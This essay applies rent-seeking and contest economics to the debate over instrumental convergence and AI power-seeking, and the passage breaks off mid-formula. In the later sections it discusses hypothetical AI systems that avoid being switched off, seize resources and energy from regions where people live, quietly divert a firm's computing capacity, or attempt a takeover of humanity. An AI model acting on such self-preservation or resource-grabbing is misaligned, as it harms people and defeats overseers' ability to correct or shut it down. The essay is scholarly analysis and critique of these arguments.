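# What rent-seeking economics can and cannot say about AI power-seeking

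## Rents, contests and instrumental goals

Rent-seeking is the spending of resources to obtain or keep a gain without adding to total output. Economists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in connection with monopolies, tariffs and government licences. Instrumental convergence is the idea, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek many of the same things, including resources, because those things would help them achieve their goals. The two ideas developed in separate literatures, but an import licence can illustrate both.

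Suppose a government allows ten machines into the country each year and gives one firm the licence to import all ten. Each machine costs 10 to buy abroad, ship and sell, including an ordinary profit for the importer. Because only ten come in, each sells for 20. The firm makes an extra 10 on each machine, so the licence is worth 100 a year. That 100 is a *rent*, a gain above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use.

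The 100 comes from the people who buy the machines. It is a *transfer*, which moves wealth from one party to another without changing the total. If this were the only effect, the transfer might be unfair, but it would not be waste.

But five firms want the licence. Each spends 16 on an office near the ministry, a consultant and a report on why it should be chosen. These are *sunk outlays*, because a firm cannot get the money back whether it wins or loses. Each firm has a one in five chance of winning 100, which is worth 20 on average, so spending 16 to take part makes sense. The winner gains 84 and the four losers lose 16 each. Together the firms have spent 80 on a prize of 100, which leaves them only 20 better off as a group. *Dissipation* is total outlays divided by the value of the prize, here 0.8. The consultants and office staff could have been producing something else.

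A *contest* is a game of this sort, in which players make outlays they cannot recover to win a prize or a share of it. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* (2007) distinguishes contests, in which people fight over property rights, from ordinary markets, in which they trade rights that are already settled. Corchón defines a contest by its players, the efforts open to them, the prize, the cost of effort, and a contest success function, which turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning or shares of the prize. A player's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. The best-known contest success function, in its simplest form, makes each player's chance equal to its share of the total effort. With five equal firms and a prize of 100, it leads each firm to spend 16.

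### The loss that the older measure left out

In 1960 an economist measuring the harm done by this quota would have ignored the 80 and measured only the loss from the machines it kept out. If buyers would take twenty machines at a price of 10, and one fewer for every rise of 1 in the price, they take ten at a price of 20. The ten missing machines were worth between 10 and 20 to the buyers who went without them, or 15 on average, and would have cost 10 each to supply, so the loss is ten times 5, or 50. On a supply-and-demand diagram this loss is a triangle, which economists call the Harberger triangle after Arnold Harberger, who estimated its size for American monopolies in 1954. The 100 is the rectangle beside it, which the economist would have left out of the harm because it was only a transfer.

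The triangles turned out to be tiny. In a memoir, *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), the economist Gordon Tullock reprints the estimates then in circulation. Harberger's figure for monopoly in the United States was 0.07 percent of national product, and another author's was 0.01 percent. Most of the estimates for tariffs were a fraction of one percent. Economists had spent decades denouncing practices that, by their own measurements, hardly mattered. Harvey Leibenstein suggested in 1966 that the real loss came from protected firms growing slack and letting their costs rise. Tullock did not believe it, because the owner of a protected firm has as much use for an extra dollar as anyone else, and so has a reason to keep costs down.

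His own answer, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), was that firms spend resources to win the rectangle. A firm that could secure a monopoly profit of 100 by spending 99 would spend the 99. Proper accounts would then show a profit of 1, and a statistician would conclude from them that the monopoly was nearly harmless. In the licence example, counting this spending raises the loss from 50 to 130, the triangle plus what the five firms spent. The loss could reach 150 if they spent the whole value of the prize. Hillman and Long (2017), in the survey *Rent Seeking*, add that the holder of a monopoly also spends money defending it, and that this spending is part of the loss too.

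The title includes "theft" because theft uses up resources as well as transferring them. A burglar who takes 100 from a house leaves the total unchanged, but the burglar has already bought tools and spent nights watching the street, and the householder has bought locks. Hillman and Long stress that several would-be thieves prepare before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the loss has already happened when the money changes hands. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock 1971) extends the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. Theft and war are the cases closest to the worry about AI, since neither requires a government body to award the prize.

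Three journals rejected Tullock's 1967 paper, and one referee advised cutting the part about theft. It appeared in the *Western Economic Journal*, which was young and obscure, and few people noticed it. In 1974 the *American Economic Review*, one of the three journals that had rejected it, published a paper by Anne Krueger that presented much the same idea and introduced the term "rent-seeking". Krueger did not cite Tullock's paper and probably had not seen it.

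### Krueger's import licences

Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) begins with how firms compete under real licensing systems. When a government allocates licences for industrial materials in proportion to factory capacity, a firm may build capacity it doesn't need in order to get more licences. When wholesalers receive licences in proportion to their applications, too many enter the trade and each stays too small to be efficient. When officials decide case by case, firms send people to the capital, move their offices there, hire the officials' relatives, or pay bribes.

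Krueger argues that bribery uses up resources as well as transferring money from firms to officials. Bribes make government posts more valuable, so part of the contest for rents becomes a competition for those posts. People spend money and years on the schooling the posts require, or sit unemployed while they wait for one.

Her model shows why she thought the waste could equal the whole rent. People in a small country can farm, distribute imported goods, or seek import licences. Once the government caps imports, distributing pays better than farming, so people leave the land to try for licences. They keep leaving until the average return to distributors and licence seekers, taken together, has fallen to the farm wage. Write $w$ for the farm wage, $L_D$ for the number of people needed to distribute the imports and $L_R$ for the number seeking licences. Total income from distribution must then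 equal $w(L_D + L_R)$. The distributors would have done the work for $wL_D$. The rent is the difference:

$$R = w(L_D + L_R) - wL_D = wL_R$$

With a rent of 100 and a farm wage of 10, ten people leave the fields to seek import licences. Together they forgo 100 in wages, which equals the rent, and the country imports no more than it did before. (If they all went back, the extra food would be worth somewhat less than 100, because each additional farmhand adds a little less than the one before.) The rent is fully dissipated because entry is free, so people keep joining until there is nothing left to gain.

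Krueger then estimated the size of the rents. For India in 1964, her total was 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of that, about 5 percent of national income. A government committee had reported that licences were worth between 100 and 500 percent of their face value, and Krueger cautiously used 75 percent. Most of the remainder came from price and distribution controls on goods such as steel, cement and cars. She left out investment licences because she had no sound way to value them.

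The Turkish data were better. A sample of goods covering about a tenth of the country's imports in 1968 cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges. Wholesalers sold the same goods for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed them a 50 percent markup for ordinary costs, which leaves 1,404 million as the value of the licences, over two and a half times the border price. Applying that ratio to all recorded imports, which were 6 percent of national income, gives licence rents of about 15 percent of gross national product (GNP).

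These figures measure the value of the rents in India and Turkey, though people often cite them as the cost of rent-seeking. Krueger wrote that the degree of competition for rents was difficult, if not impossible, to observe. She argued that rents so large would surely attract competition, and she offered the totals as a measure of waste only to readers who agreed. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, later put the cost at 30 to 45 percent of GNP, using data for 1980–81. They covered many more controls, including those on capital and labour markets, but they also assumed that the waste equals the rent, so their much larger estimate is no better as evidence that the money was spent. Hillman and Long note that Tullock came to think complete dissipation unlikely because he saw far less rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest. If each player spends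 sensibly given what the others do, the waste cannot exceed the rent, so Krueger's figures are an upper limit on the waste.

### Why different agents would want the same prize

Neither Tullock nor Krueger had to explain why a firm would want 100, since money is useful for nearly anything. One of the five owners in the licence example may want to retire to the coast, another to endow a hospital, and a third to buy out a brother. Those are *final goals*, things an agent wants for their own sake. The licence is an *instrumental goal*, which each owner wants because it helps with something else. The owners therefore compete for the same licence even if their final goals have nothing in common.

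The instrumental convergence thesis is a much broader version of that observation, applied to machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these instrumental goals, and an observer may be able to predict part of what such an agent will do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

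Bostrom's candidate instrumental goals include survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. One of his examples is a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Even with no ill will towards people and no fondness for wealth, it has a reason to gather computers and energy, because they would let it calculate more decimals. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then calculate none. Omohundro (2007) had already made a similar case in *The Basic AI Drives*, using "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom found the word a little misleading because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

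*Power*, in this literature, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, which includes political office but also much more ordinary advantages. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the term to cover most of the items on Bostrom's list, because an agent that survives has at least some ability to affect the world, and resources, information and intelligence all increase that ability. The inference from "useful for many goals" to "many agents will pursue it" is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support fears of catastrophe.

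### Two theories and one prize

Contest economics usually takes the value of a prize as given and studies how much rivals spend to win it. The instrumental convergence argument tries to explain why very different agents would want the same prize, but writers on AI have said much less about how hard it is to acquire resources when somebody else is spending to keep them. Bostrom recognized this gap. He wrote that agents competing with others of similar power may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort, and that the presence of powerful rivals complicates the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

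We can use the two theories together to ask whether an AI system that wanted computers, money or territory that people now hold would fight for them, how hard it would fight, and how much the fight would use up. When five importers compete for a licence, hardly anyone outside the trade cares which one gets it, so the waste is most of what matters. But in a contest between an AI and humanity, who wins may matter much more than what the two sides spend.

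Few authors seem to have combined the two theories. The nearest attempt is probably Gans (2017), *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, which uses a "jungle" economy, where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. In this model, an AI starts with no strength and can use resources to gain more. If each further step brings in more resources than it uses, the AI becomes the strongest agent and ends up with everything. Gans argues that the AI might hold back, because to grow strong it would have to switch on a second, power-gathering AI that it could not control. However, the humans in the model have a fixed strength. They do not strengthen their defences as the AI grows stronger, so there is no contest in the economist's sense.

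More recent papers leave out the same piece in other ways. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover that has a fixed cost and always succeeds. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a superintelligence may steal from humans or trade with them, and humans can flee to a rival if it is only locally dominant. The paper models the choice among these moves, but not how much each side should spend on the struggle. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) is about an AI agent that quietly diverts part of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task, which is closer to embezzlement than to a fight. Several models in the following sections therefore apply standard results about contests to a case that the economists who derived them did not have in mind.

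## How a contest uses up its prize

Each of the five importers in the licence example spent 16 because that was the best response to what the other four were spending. The figure comes from a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, which is still the usual starting point for work on contests. Its players are identical, care only about their average winnings, and choose how much to spend at the same time.

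### The Tullock contest

Suppose $n$ players compete for a prize worth $V$, and player $i$ spends $x_i$. That player's chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}$$

The exponent $r$ is the *decisiveness* of the contest, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. At $r = 0$ the winner is random, regardless of spending. At $r = 1$ the contest works like a raffle where each unit of money buys one ticket, so someone who outspends a single rival two to one wins 67 percent of the time. The same lead gives a 59 percent chance at $r = 0.5$ and an 80 percent chance at $r = 2$.

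A player's expected payoff is $p_i V - x_i$. Spending more makes sense as long as one more unit of outlay adds more than one unit to expected winnings, so at the best outlay it adds exactly one. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$, while everyone else's outlay stays fixed, turns this into the first-order condition

$$\frac{r\,x_i^{r-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j^r}{\left(\sum_j x_j^r\right)^2}\,V = 1$$

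Because the players are alike, we can look for a single outlay $x$ that is best for each of them when all the others choose it too. With $x$ in place of every outlay, the top of the fraction becomes $r(n-1)x^{2r-1}$ and the bottom becomes $n^2x^{2r}$. Most of the powers of $x$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{r(n-1)V}{n^2x} = 1 \quad\text{and so}\quad x = \frac{r(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own spending. The $n$ players together spend $r(n-1)V/n$, so dissipation, the share of the prize's value $V$ that they spend, is $r(n-1)/n$.

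With a prize of 100, two players and $r = 1$, each player spends 25. Together they spend 50, and each comes out 25 ahead on average. Neither would gain by changing that amount. If one player spent 26 instead, their chance of winning would rise from 50 percent to about 50.98 percent, adding about 0.98 to their expected winnings for 1 more in spending. Spending 24 would save 1 but reduce expected winnings by about 1.02. With ten players, each spends 9, but the total rises to 90 and each expects to gain 1.

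When $r$ exceeds $n/(n-1)$, which is 2 for two players and about 1.11 for ten, the formula gives total spending greater than the prize. It then no longer describes an equilibrium, because each player's expected payoff, $V/n - x$, is negative. Corchón writes this payoff as $V(n - r(n-1))/n^2$. At $r = 3$, two players following the formula would each spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, and either would do better by spending nothing.

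*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives a more general version of this argument. Anyone can spend nothing and lose nothing, so in equilibrium nobody's expected payoff is below zero. Adding up all the players' payoffs then shows that their total outlay cannot exceed the prize.

### When the highest outlay always wins

As $r$ grows very large, even a tiny lead decides the winner. The contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize.

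No fixed pair of bids is stable in such an auction. If two rivals both spend 40, either could spend 41 and win for certain. The other would then lose its 40, and would have done better to spend 42 or nothing. But if the other spends nothing, the leader should cut its bid to 1, and then a bid of 2 would win. Some economists concluded that the game had no equilibrium.

Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that it has one in which the players choose their outlays at random. The probability that a player spends no more than $x$ is

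$$F(x) = \left(\frac{x}{V}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

When two players compete for a prize of 100, each is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100. A player who spends 30 outspends the rival 30 percent of the time, so they win 30 on average and break even. Every other amount up to 100 also breaks even on average, so neither player has a reason to stop randomizing. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the whole value of the prize.

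The total spent averages 100 for any number of players, but individual bids vary widely. With ten players, each spends 10 on average, but less than 0.2 half of the time and more than 50 about 7 percent of the time. The total also varies between auctions, and two rivals together spend more than the prize half of the time. Hillman and Samet add that a war of attrition, in which whoever holds out longest wins, also uses up the whole prize on average.

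| Rule | Chance of winning when outspending one rival two to one | Total spent by 2 players | By 5 players | By 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, r = 0.5 | 59% | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| Tullock, r = 1 | 67% | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Tullock, r = 2 | 80% | 100 | formula fails | formula fails |
| All-pay auction | 100% | 100 on average | 100 on average | 100 on average |

### Free entry

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, also concluded that rivals spend the whole prize, but for different reasons. He assumed that the cost of trying to obtain a monopoly does not rise as more firms try, and that anyone can try, so firms keep spending until their expected profit is zero. If ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth \$1 million, each spends \$100,000. In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, each of the ten would spend \$90,000 and have an expected profit of \$10,000.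 On Posner's view, that profit would attract more firms.

The number of players who enter depends on the entry cost. At $r = 1$, each of $n$ players expects to gain $V/n^2$ before subtracting that cost. Suppose the prize is 100 and entry costs 1. Ten players enter, because their expected gain then equals the entry cost. They spend 90 on the contest and 10 on entry, for a total equal to the prize. If entry costs 4, five players enter and spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entry. Cornes and Hartley proved that total spending, including entry costs, comes close to the whole prize whenever entry is cheap, even if $r$ is below 1.

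When entry is expensive, part of the prize can be left over. At a fee of 16, two players enter and spend 50 on the contest and 32 on fees, for a total of 82. A third player stays out because it could expect to gain only about 11 from the contest, less than the fee.

The fee could also be the wage people give up to enter the contest, as in Krueger's model of import licences. In Corchón's version, more people enter when the prize is larger or when ordinary work pays less.

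Posner also gives an example of firms competing away a rent after entering a market. American regulators kept air fares above cost. The airlines could not undercut each other on price, so they competed by improving service until their costs rose to meet the fares. Passengers got some benefit from the better service, so this spending was not all waste. Dissipation measures what the players spend, which equals the social loss only if the spending produces nothing of value.

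### What makes rivals spend less

In the Tullock contest, total spending is lower when there are fewer players or when luck matters more. Two players at $r = 0.5$ together spend a quarter of the prize. Total spending also falls when the rivals differ in strength, which will matter for contests between an AI and people.

A rising marginal cost of effort has the same effect as a lower $r$. Suppose that producing effort $e$ costs $e^2$. A player who spends $s$ then gets $\sqrt{s}$ of effort, so a contest that has $r = 1$ in terms of effort has $r = 0.5$ in terms of money, and two players spend 25 in total instead of 50. If costs rise because the contestants bid up the fees of a few good lobbyists, part of the spending is itself a rent that goes to the lobbyists, as Posner points out in a footnote, and the real waste is smaller than the money spent.

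Risk aversion also usually lowers outlays, because players lose what they spend whether or not they win. Hillman and Samet proved that risk-averse players in an all-pay auction spend less in total, on average, than the prize is worth, however many players there are. This is also the standard result for Tullock contests, although economists have found counterexamples.

A minimum bid can reduce the total that rivals spend. If no one may bid less than 20 in an all-pay auction for 100, each of two rivals stays out a fifth of the time. Both stay out in 4 percent of cases, and nobody gets the prize, so they spend 96 between them on average. With more rivals the average total falls, and it approaches 80 when there are very many.

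The effect of sharing the prize depends on the rule it replaces. If two players switch from an all-pay auction to dividing the prize of 100 in proportion to their outlays, their total outlay falls from 100 to 50. If sharing replaces a raffle with $r = 1$, it changes nothing for players who care only about their average payoff, because half of the prize for certain is worth the same to them as an even chance of all of it.

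Many struggles also last for more than one round. Deng, Fu and colleagues studied contests made up of a series of battles, such as a tug-of-war or a best-of-seven match, in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026). They found that discouragement often keeps the players from using up the whole prize, even if the series can go on forever. They also designed a contest with an incumbent and challengers in which the players use up nearly the whole prize, because a volatile environment keeps up the incentive to fight.

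### What people do in the laboratory

Contestants' effort is hard to observe outside the laboratory, but experimenters can set the prize, the number of players and the success function, and record every outlay. Usually each participant receives some money, decides how much of it to spend, and wins the prize with a probability equal to their share of total spending. Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989, with pairs of people competing for \$8. The equilibrium outlay was \$2 each, and the average actual outlay was \$2.24.

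Most later experiments found a much larger gap. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta 2013) covers 30 studies of contests with $r = 1$ and equal players. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by 10 to 256 percent. The median excess was 72 percent. At that rate, two players competing for a prize of 100 would together spend 86 instead of 50, and four would spend 129 instead of 75. In several of the studies, participants lost money on average.

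The excess grows with the number of players. Lim, Matros and Turocy ran contests for a prize of 1,000, with these results:

| Players | Equilibrium outlay each | Average outlay each | Total as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 2.93 |

People facing eight rivals each spent about as much as people facing one, when they should have spent far less. Together, the nine contestants spent almost three times the prize's value.

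Individuals also differ a great deal in how much they spend, although in equilibrium they would all spend the same amount. In one experiment with four players and a prize of 80, the equilibrium was 15 each. Players spent 26 on average, but some consistently spent much more than others, and the same person's spending varied from round to round. In one study, women spent 25 percent more than men. In another, pairs who had to agree on a bid spent 25 percent less than people deciding alone. People spend less with practice, but usually still more than the equilibrium amount.

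Sheremeta's figures give small and large studies equal weight. Chowdhury and Marini (2023) warn that equal weighting falls short of good practice in meta-analysis. Their comment, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reuses Sheremeta's data and title, and they had to weight the studies equally too because the sample sizes and standard errors they needed were unavailable. With more variables in the analysis, they again found more overspending in larger groups, and also when people played only once. The general pattern of overspending seems solid to me, but I would not rely heavily on the exact figure of 72 percent.

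### Why people overspend

Simple mistakes seem to account for much of the overspending. The penalty for overspending is small. If your rival spends 25 on a prize of 100, raising your own spending from 25 to 50 cuts your expected payoff only from 25 to about 17. Someone who overspends and wins may also never notice the mistake.

Sheremeta tested this by changing how much money people had to spend. Four players competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium outlay was 22.5 per player. Those who received 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who received 40 spent 21.0. People choosing at random would have averaged 30 and 20. The two studies without significant overspending also gave people little to spend compared with the prize. But a larger allowance also makes people richer, which may change how they play even if they make no mistakes.

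Wrong beliefs about rivals may explain some of the overspending in contests with more than two players. Sheremeta argues that they cannot explain it, because whether you expect your rivals to spend too much or too little, your best reply is to spend less than the equilibrium amount. That is true for two players. With a prize of 100, the equilibrium outlay is 25, and your best reply is 24 whether your rival spends 16 or 36. But with four players, the equilibrium outlay is 18.75, and someone who expects the other three to spend only 40 in total should spend about 23.

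Many people also like to win. At the end of one of Sheremeta's experiments, participants could bid for a prize worth nothing. More than 40 percent spent money on it, and they tended to be the people who had spent more on the real prize. Some may have bid because they thought the experimenter expected them to. Other studies found that people who care about beating others spend more. An AI system may not share this desire to win.

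*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) analyses players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. If their overconfidence is small relative to the number of players, everyone spends more and the total can exceed the prize, but if it is large, they spend less. In both cases, overconfidence draws more people into the contest.

### The Tullock paradox

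Outside the laboratory, by contrast, firms and interest groups often seem to spend very little on lobbying compared with what they stand to gain. Economists call this puzzle the *Tullock paradox*. It led Tullock to doubt the full-dissipation argument, which he thought could "explain too much".

Part of the answer may be that observers miss much of the spending. Posner argued that when the outcome is uncertain, most of the money goes into attempts that fail, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns or rejected applications for bank charters. Some of the spending also doesn't look like lobbying, such as the spare factory capacity in Krueger's account of import licences, which would not have appeared in any register of lobbyists.

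Free riding can also keep outlays low. Suppose two industries, each made up of ten equal firms, fight over a rule worth 100 to the winning side. Each firm would gain only 10 from winning and hopes the other nine will pay for the campaign. Corchón shows that when each extra unit of effort costs the same, a group's total effort depends only on what winning is worth to each member, not on how many members it has. At $r = 1$ each industry therefore spends 2.5, for a total of 5. Two single firms competing for the same 100 would spend a total of 50.

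Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, list other explanations, including risk aversion, rivals who value the prize differently, and uncertainty about how many rivals there are. None of these explains why people in laboratories spend too much. Their own proposal is meant to account for both facts. They suppose that contestants judge what they win separately from what they spend, and that each extra dollar of winnings matters less than the one before. If $v(z)$ is the value a player puts on winning $z$, and $n$ players share a prize of $Z$, dissipation at a constant marginal cost is

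$$D = \frac{n-1}{n}\,v'\!\left(\frac{Z}{n}\right)$$

Here $v'$ is the value of one more dollar of winnings, which is high when the prize is small and low when the prize is large. For example, two players with $v(z) = 10\sqrt{z}$ spend \$5 in total on a prize of \$2, \$50 on a prize of \$200, and \$500 on a prize of \$20,000, so dissipation falls from 2.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.025. Laboratory prizes are small and the stakes in lobbying are large, so the same preferences could produce too much spending in the laboratory and very little in lobbying. Dickson and colleagues find the same pattern when one player takes the whole prize.

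The formula predicts that two players will spend more than the prize only if an extra dollar won is worth more to them than two dollars spent, which is a strong assumption. It could hold for someone who enjoys winning a small prize, but it fits a company less well because a company's gains and costs go into the same accounts. Dickson and colleagues reply that the employee who runs the campaign may also care about status. The formula also doesn't explain why nine people overspend so much more than two. I think mistakes and the pleasure of winning explain more of the laboratory results, while free riding and hidden spending explain more of what happens in politics.

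### What depends on the success function

The limit on total outlays holds for any success function, as long as players can stay out and value a dollar won the same as a dollar spent. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) adds random noise to each player's effort and makes the cost proportional to the square of the effort. Doubling the prize in this model doubles the dissipation ratio, so a large enough prize would push it above the limit of 1. But a player would then do better to make no effort, so the result cannot be an equilibrium if players are free to do that. When the ratio is below 1, the model still differs from a Tullock contest with the same costs, in which the ratio would not depend on the size of the prize.

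Total spending usually rises with the number of rivals, and not only in the Tullock contest. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies people who spend money to prove their quality, as a student might by taking a difficult degree. When they compete for a fixed number of prizes, more candidates mean more waste. In one special case with a single prize, the share wasted is exactly $(n-1)/n$, the same as in a Tullock contest with $r = 1$. In an all-pay auction with a minimum bid, however, total spending falls as rivals join.

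Whether anyone competes at all also depends on the success function. In a Tullock contest, everyone spending nothing is never an equilibrium, because one player could then take the whole prize by spending a penny. But suppose the chance of winning depends on the difference in spending. Two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each with a 50 percent chance if they spend the same amount, and each unit by which one outspends the other raises that player's chance by half a percentage point. An extra unit of spending then costs 1 but adds only 0.5 to a player's expected winnings, so neither rival spends anything and dissipation is zero.

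Corchón describes the assumptions that lead to Tullock's formula. One is that each player's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the players' efforts, so it stays the same if everyone doubles their effort. This is exactly right for raffle tickets, but it is less obvious that one guard facing two attackers has the same chance as a thousand guards facing two thousand. Two equal rivals for a prize of 100 may together spend nothing, 50 or the full 100, depending on how effort turns into success. Nobody seems to have measured that relationship for a contest between an AI and people, so any estimate of how much such a contest would use up depends on an assumption about it.

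## What instrumental convergence claims and what its theorems prove

A contest model also needs a value for the prize. An AI system's reasons for valuing computers, energy or land would depend on its goals, which we may not know in advance. Defenders of instrumental convergence think we can predict that it would value these resources anyway.

Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would arrive at the same basic design as it learned and improved itself. A system with a goal has a reason to study and improve its own workings. Self-improvement leads it to clarify the goal and express it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the system prefers it. The system then behaves roughly like the rational agent of an economics textbook. Omohundro argued that such an agent would protect its utility function from changes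 and itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, but allowed for a few exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

Bostrom adds the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that a very intelligent system could want almost anything. With that addition, the argument has five steps:

1. A highly capable AI will have final goals and choose whatever serves them best.
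2. Its intelligence does not settle what those goals are, and its designers may fail to give it the ones they intended.
3. Resources, survival and a few other things would help with nearly any goal.
4. The AI will therefore pursue them.
5. People hold many of the resources and could interfere, so the AI will pursue them at people's expense, perhaps disastrously.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes a later version of Bostrom's pi example that carries the argument to its last step. In that version, the system would in many situations have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats. People might be threats, and they are certainly made of matter the system could use.

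Critics have challenged every step of the argument. Gallow notes that most technology does its job without wanting anything, and asks why very intelligent technology should be different. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. But most of the dispute is about whether we can infer what an AI would do from what would help it.

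### What helps, and what an agent would do to get it

Thorstad separates three claims. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it. The third and strongest is that they would pursue it to the point where their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the fear of catastrophe depends on the third claim, whereas many people who state the thesis claim only that power would be useful, and assume or argue that agents would therefore pursue it.

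Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire would be useful, but won't try to become one because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the money. In the contest with an entry fee of 16, a third player stayed out because the fee was more than it could expect to gain, although the prize was as useful to it as to the other two.

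Some defenders reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at low cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the cost low is assuming something about the agent's goals. That is only partly right, because trying to take something also uses up energy, equipment and time that the agent could have put towards its goal. How much it uses up depends on technology and on how hard others resist.

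### Taking resources from a region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to make Omohundro's argument mathematically precise. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent follows the plan that maximizes the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's final state doesn't affect the agent's utility.

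Suppose the agent has 10 units of energy, wants only paperclips, and can make one paperclip from each unit. It can also put 4 units into machinery in a region where people live and get 10 units back. It can therefore make 16 paperclips if it uses the region and 10 if it doesn't. If it is indifferent to what happens there, it uses the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this, which gives back at least what the agent puts in and produces something extra, a "cheap lunch".

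An agent that cares somewhat about the region may do the same. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, $U$ the utility it can get elsewhere with them, and $\Delta$ the largest difference that the region's own state can make to its utility. Every optimal plan draws resources from the region if

$$U > u + \Delta$$

In the example, $U$ is 16 and $u$ is 10, so the agent takes the energy if it values the region at less than 6 paperclips.

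An agent that could find more energy elsewhere would collect it and strip the region too, unless stripping the region used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. The agent would trade with people only as long as trading gained it more than taking their resources.

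They illustrate the result with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently scrambles the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though 1s count for more in some regions than in others. Humans live in one of the regions. If that region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in it, or all but one. If the region does count, the agent leaves at most one 0 there, because it can burn one 0 and use the energy to turn another into a 1. Either way, it destroys whatever pattern of 0s and 1s the humans preferred.

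Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that an agent that doesn't care about people will obviously treat them badly. In the toy universe, the designers set how much weight each region gets. If they give the human region a lot of weight, the agent will move resources into it. They could also cap the agent's utility, or have it avoid actions that people would probably judge catastrophic.

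Defenders can answer the point about weights by using the toy universe, where a high weight makes the agent fill the human region with 1s. That is good for people only if they want 1s. Designers would have to tell the agent both that the region matters and which of its states are good. Instructing the agent to avoid catastrophic actions is more promising, but this works only if the agent can tell which actions people would judge catastrophic and follows the instruction. The theorems do not cover either condition.

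### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) ask what most goals would make an agent do, instead of starting with an agent that ignores people. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts 90 percent as much as an immediate one, and near $\gamma = 1$ the agent is very patient.

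In the main example, the agent starts in the middle and can shut down, go left, or go right. If it shuts down, it stays in that state forever. If it goes right, it enters a room with two further states and can stay in either. The room on the left is similar, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state and can only visit it every other step. The agent cannot reverse its initial choice.

Turner and colleagues measure how well placed the agent is in a state $s$ by averaging over many possible goals:

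$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

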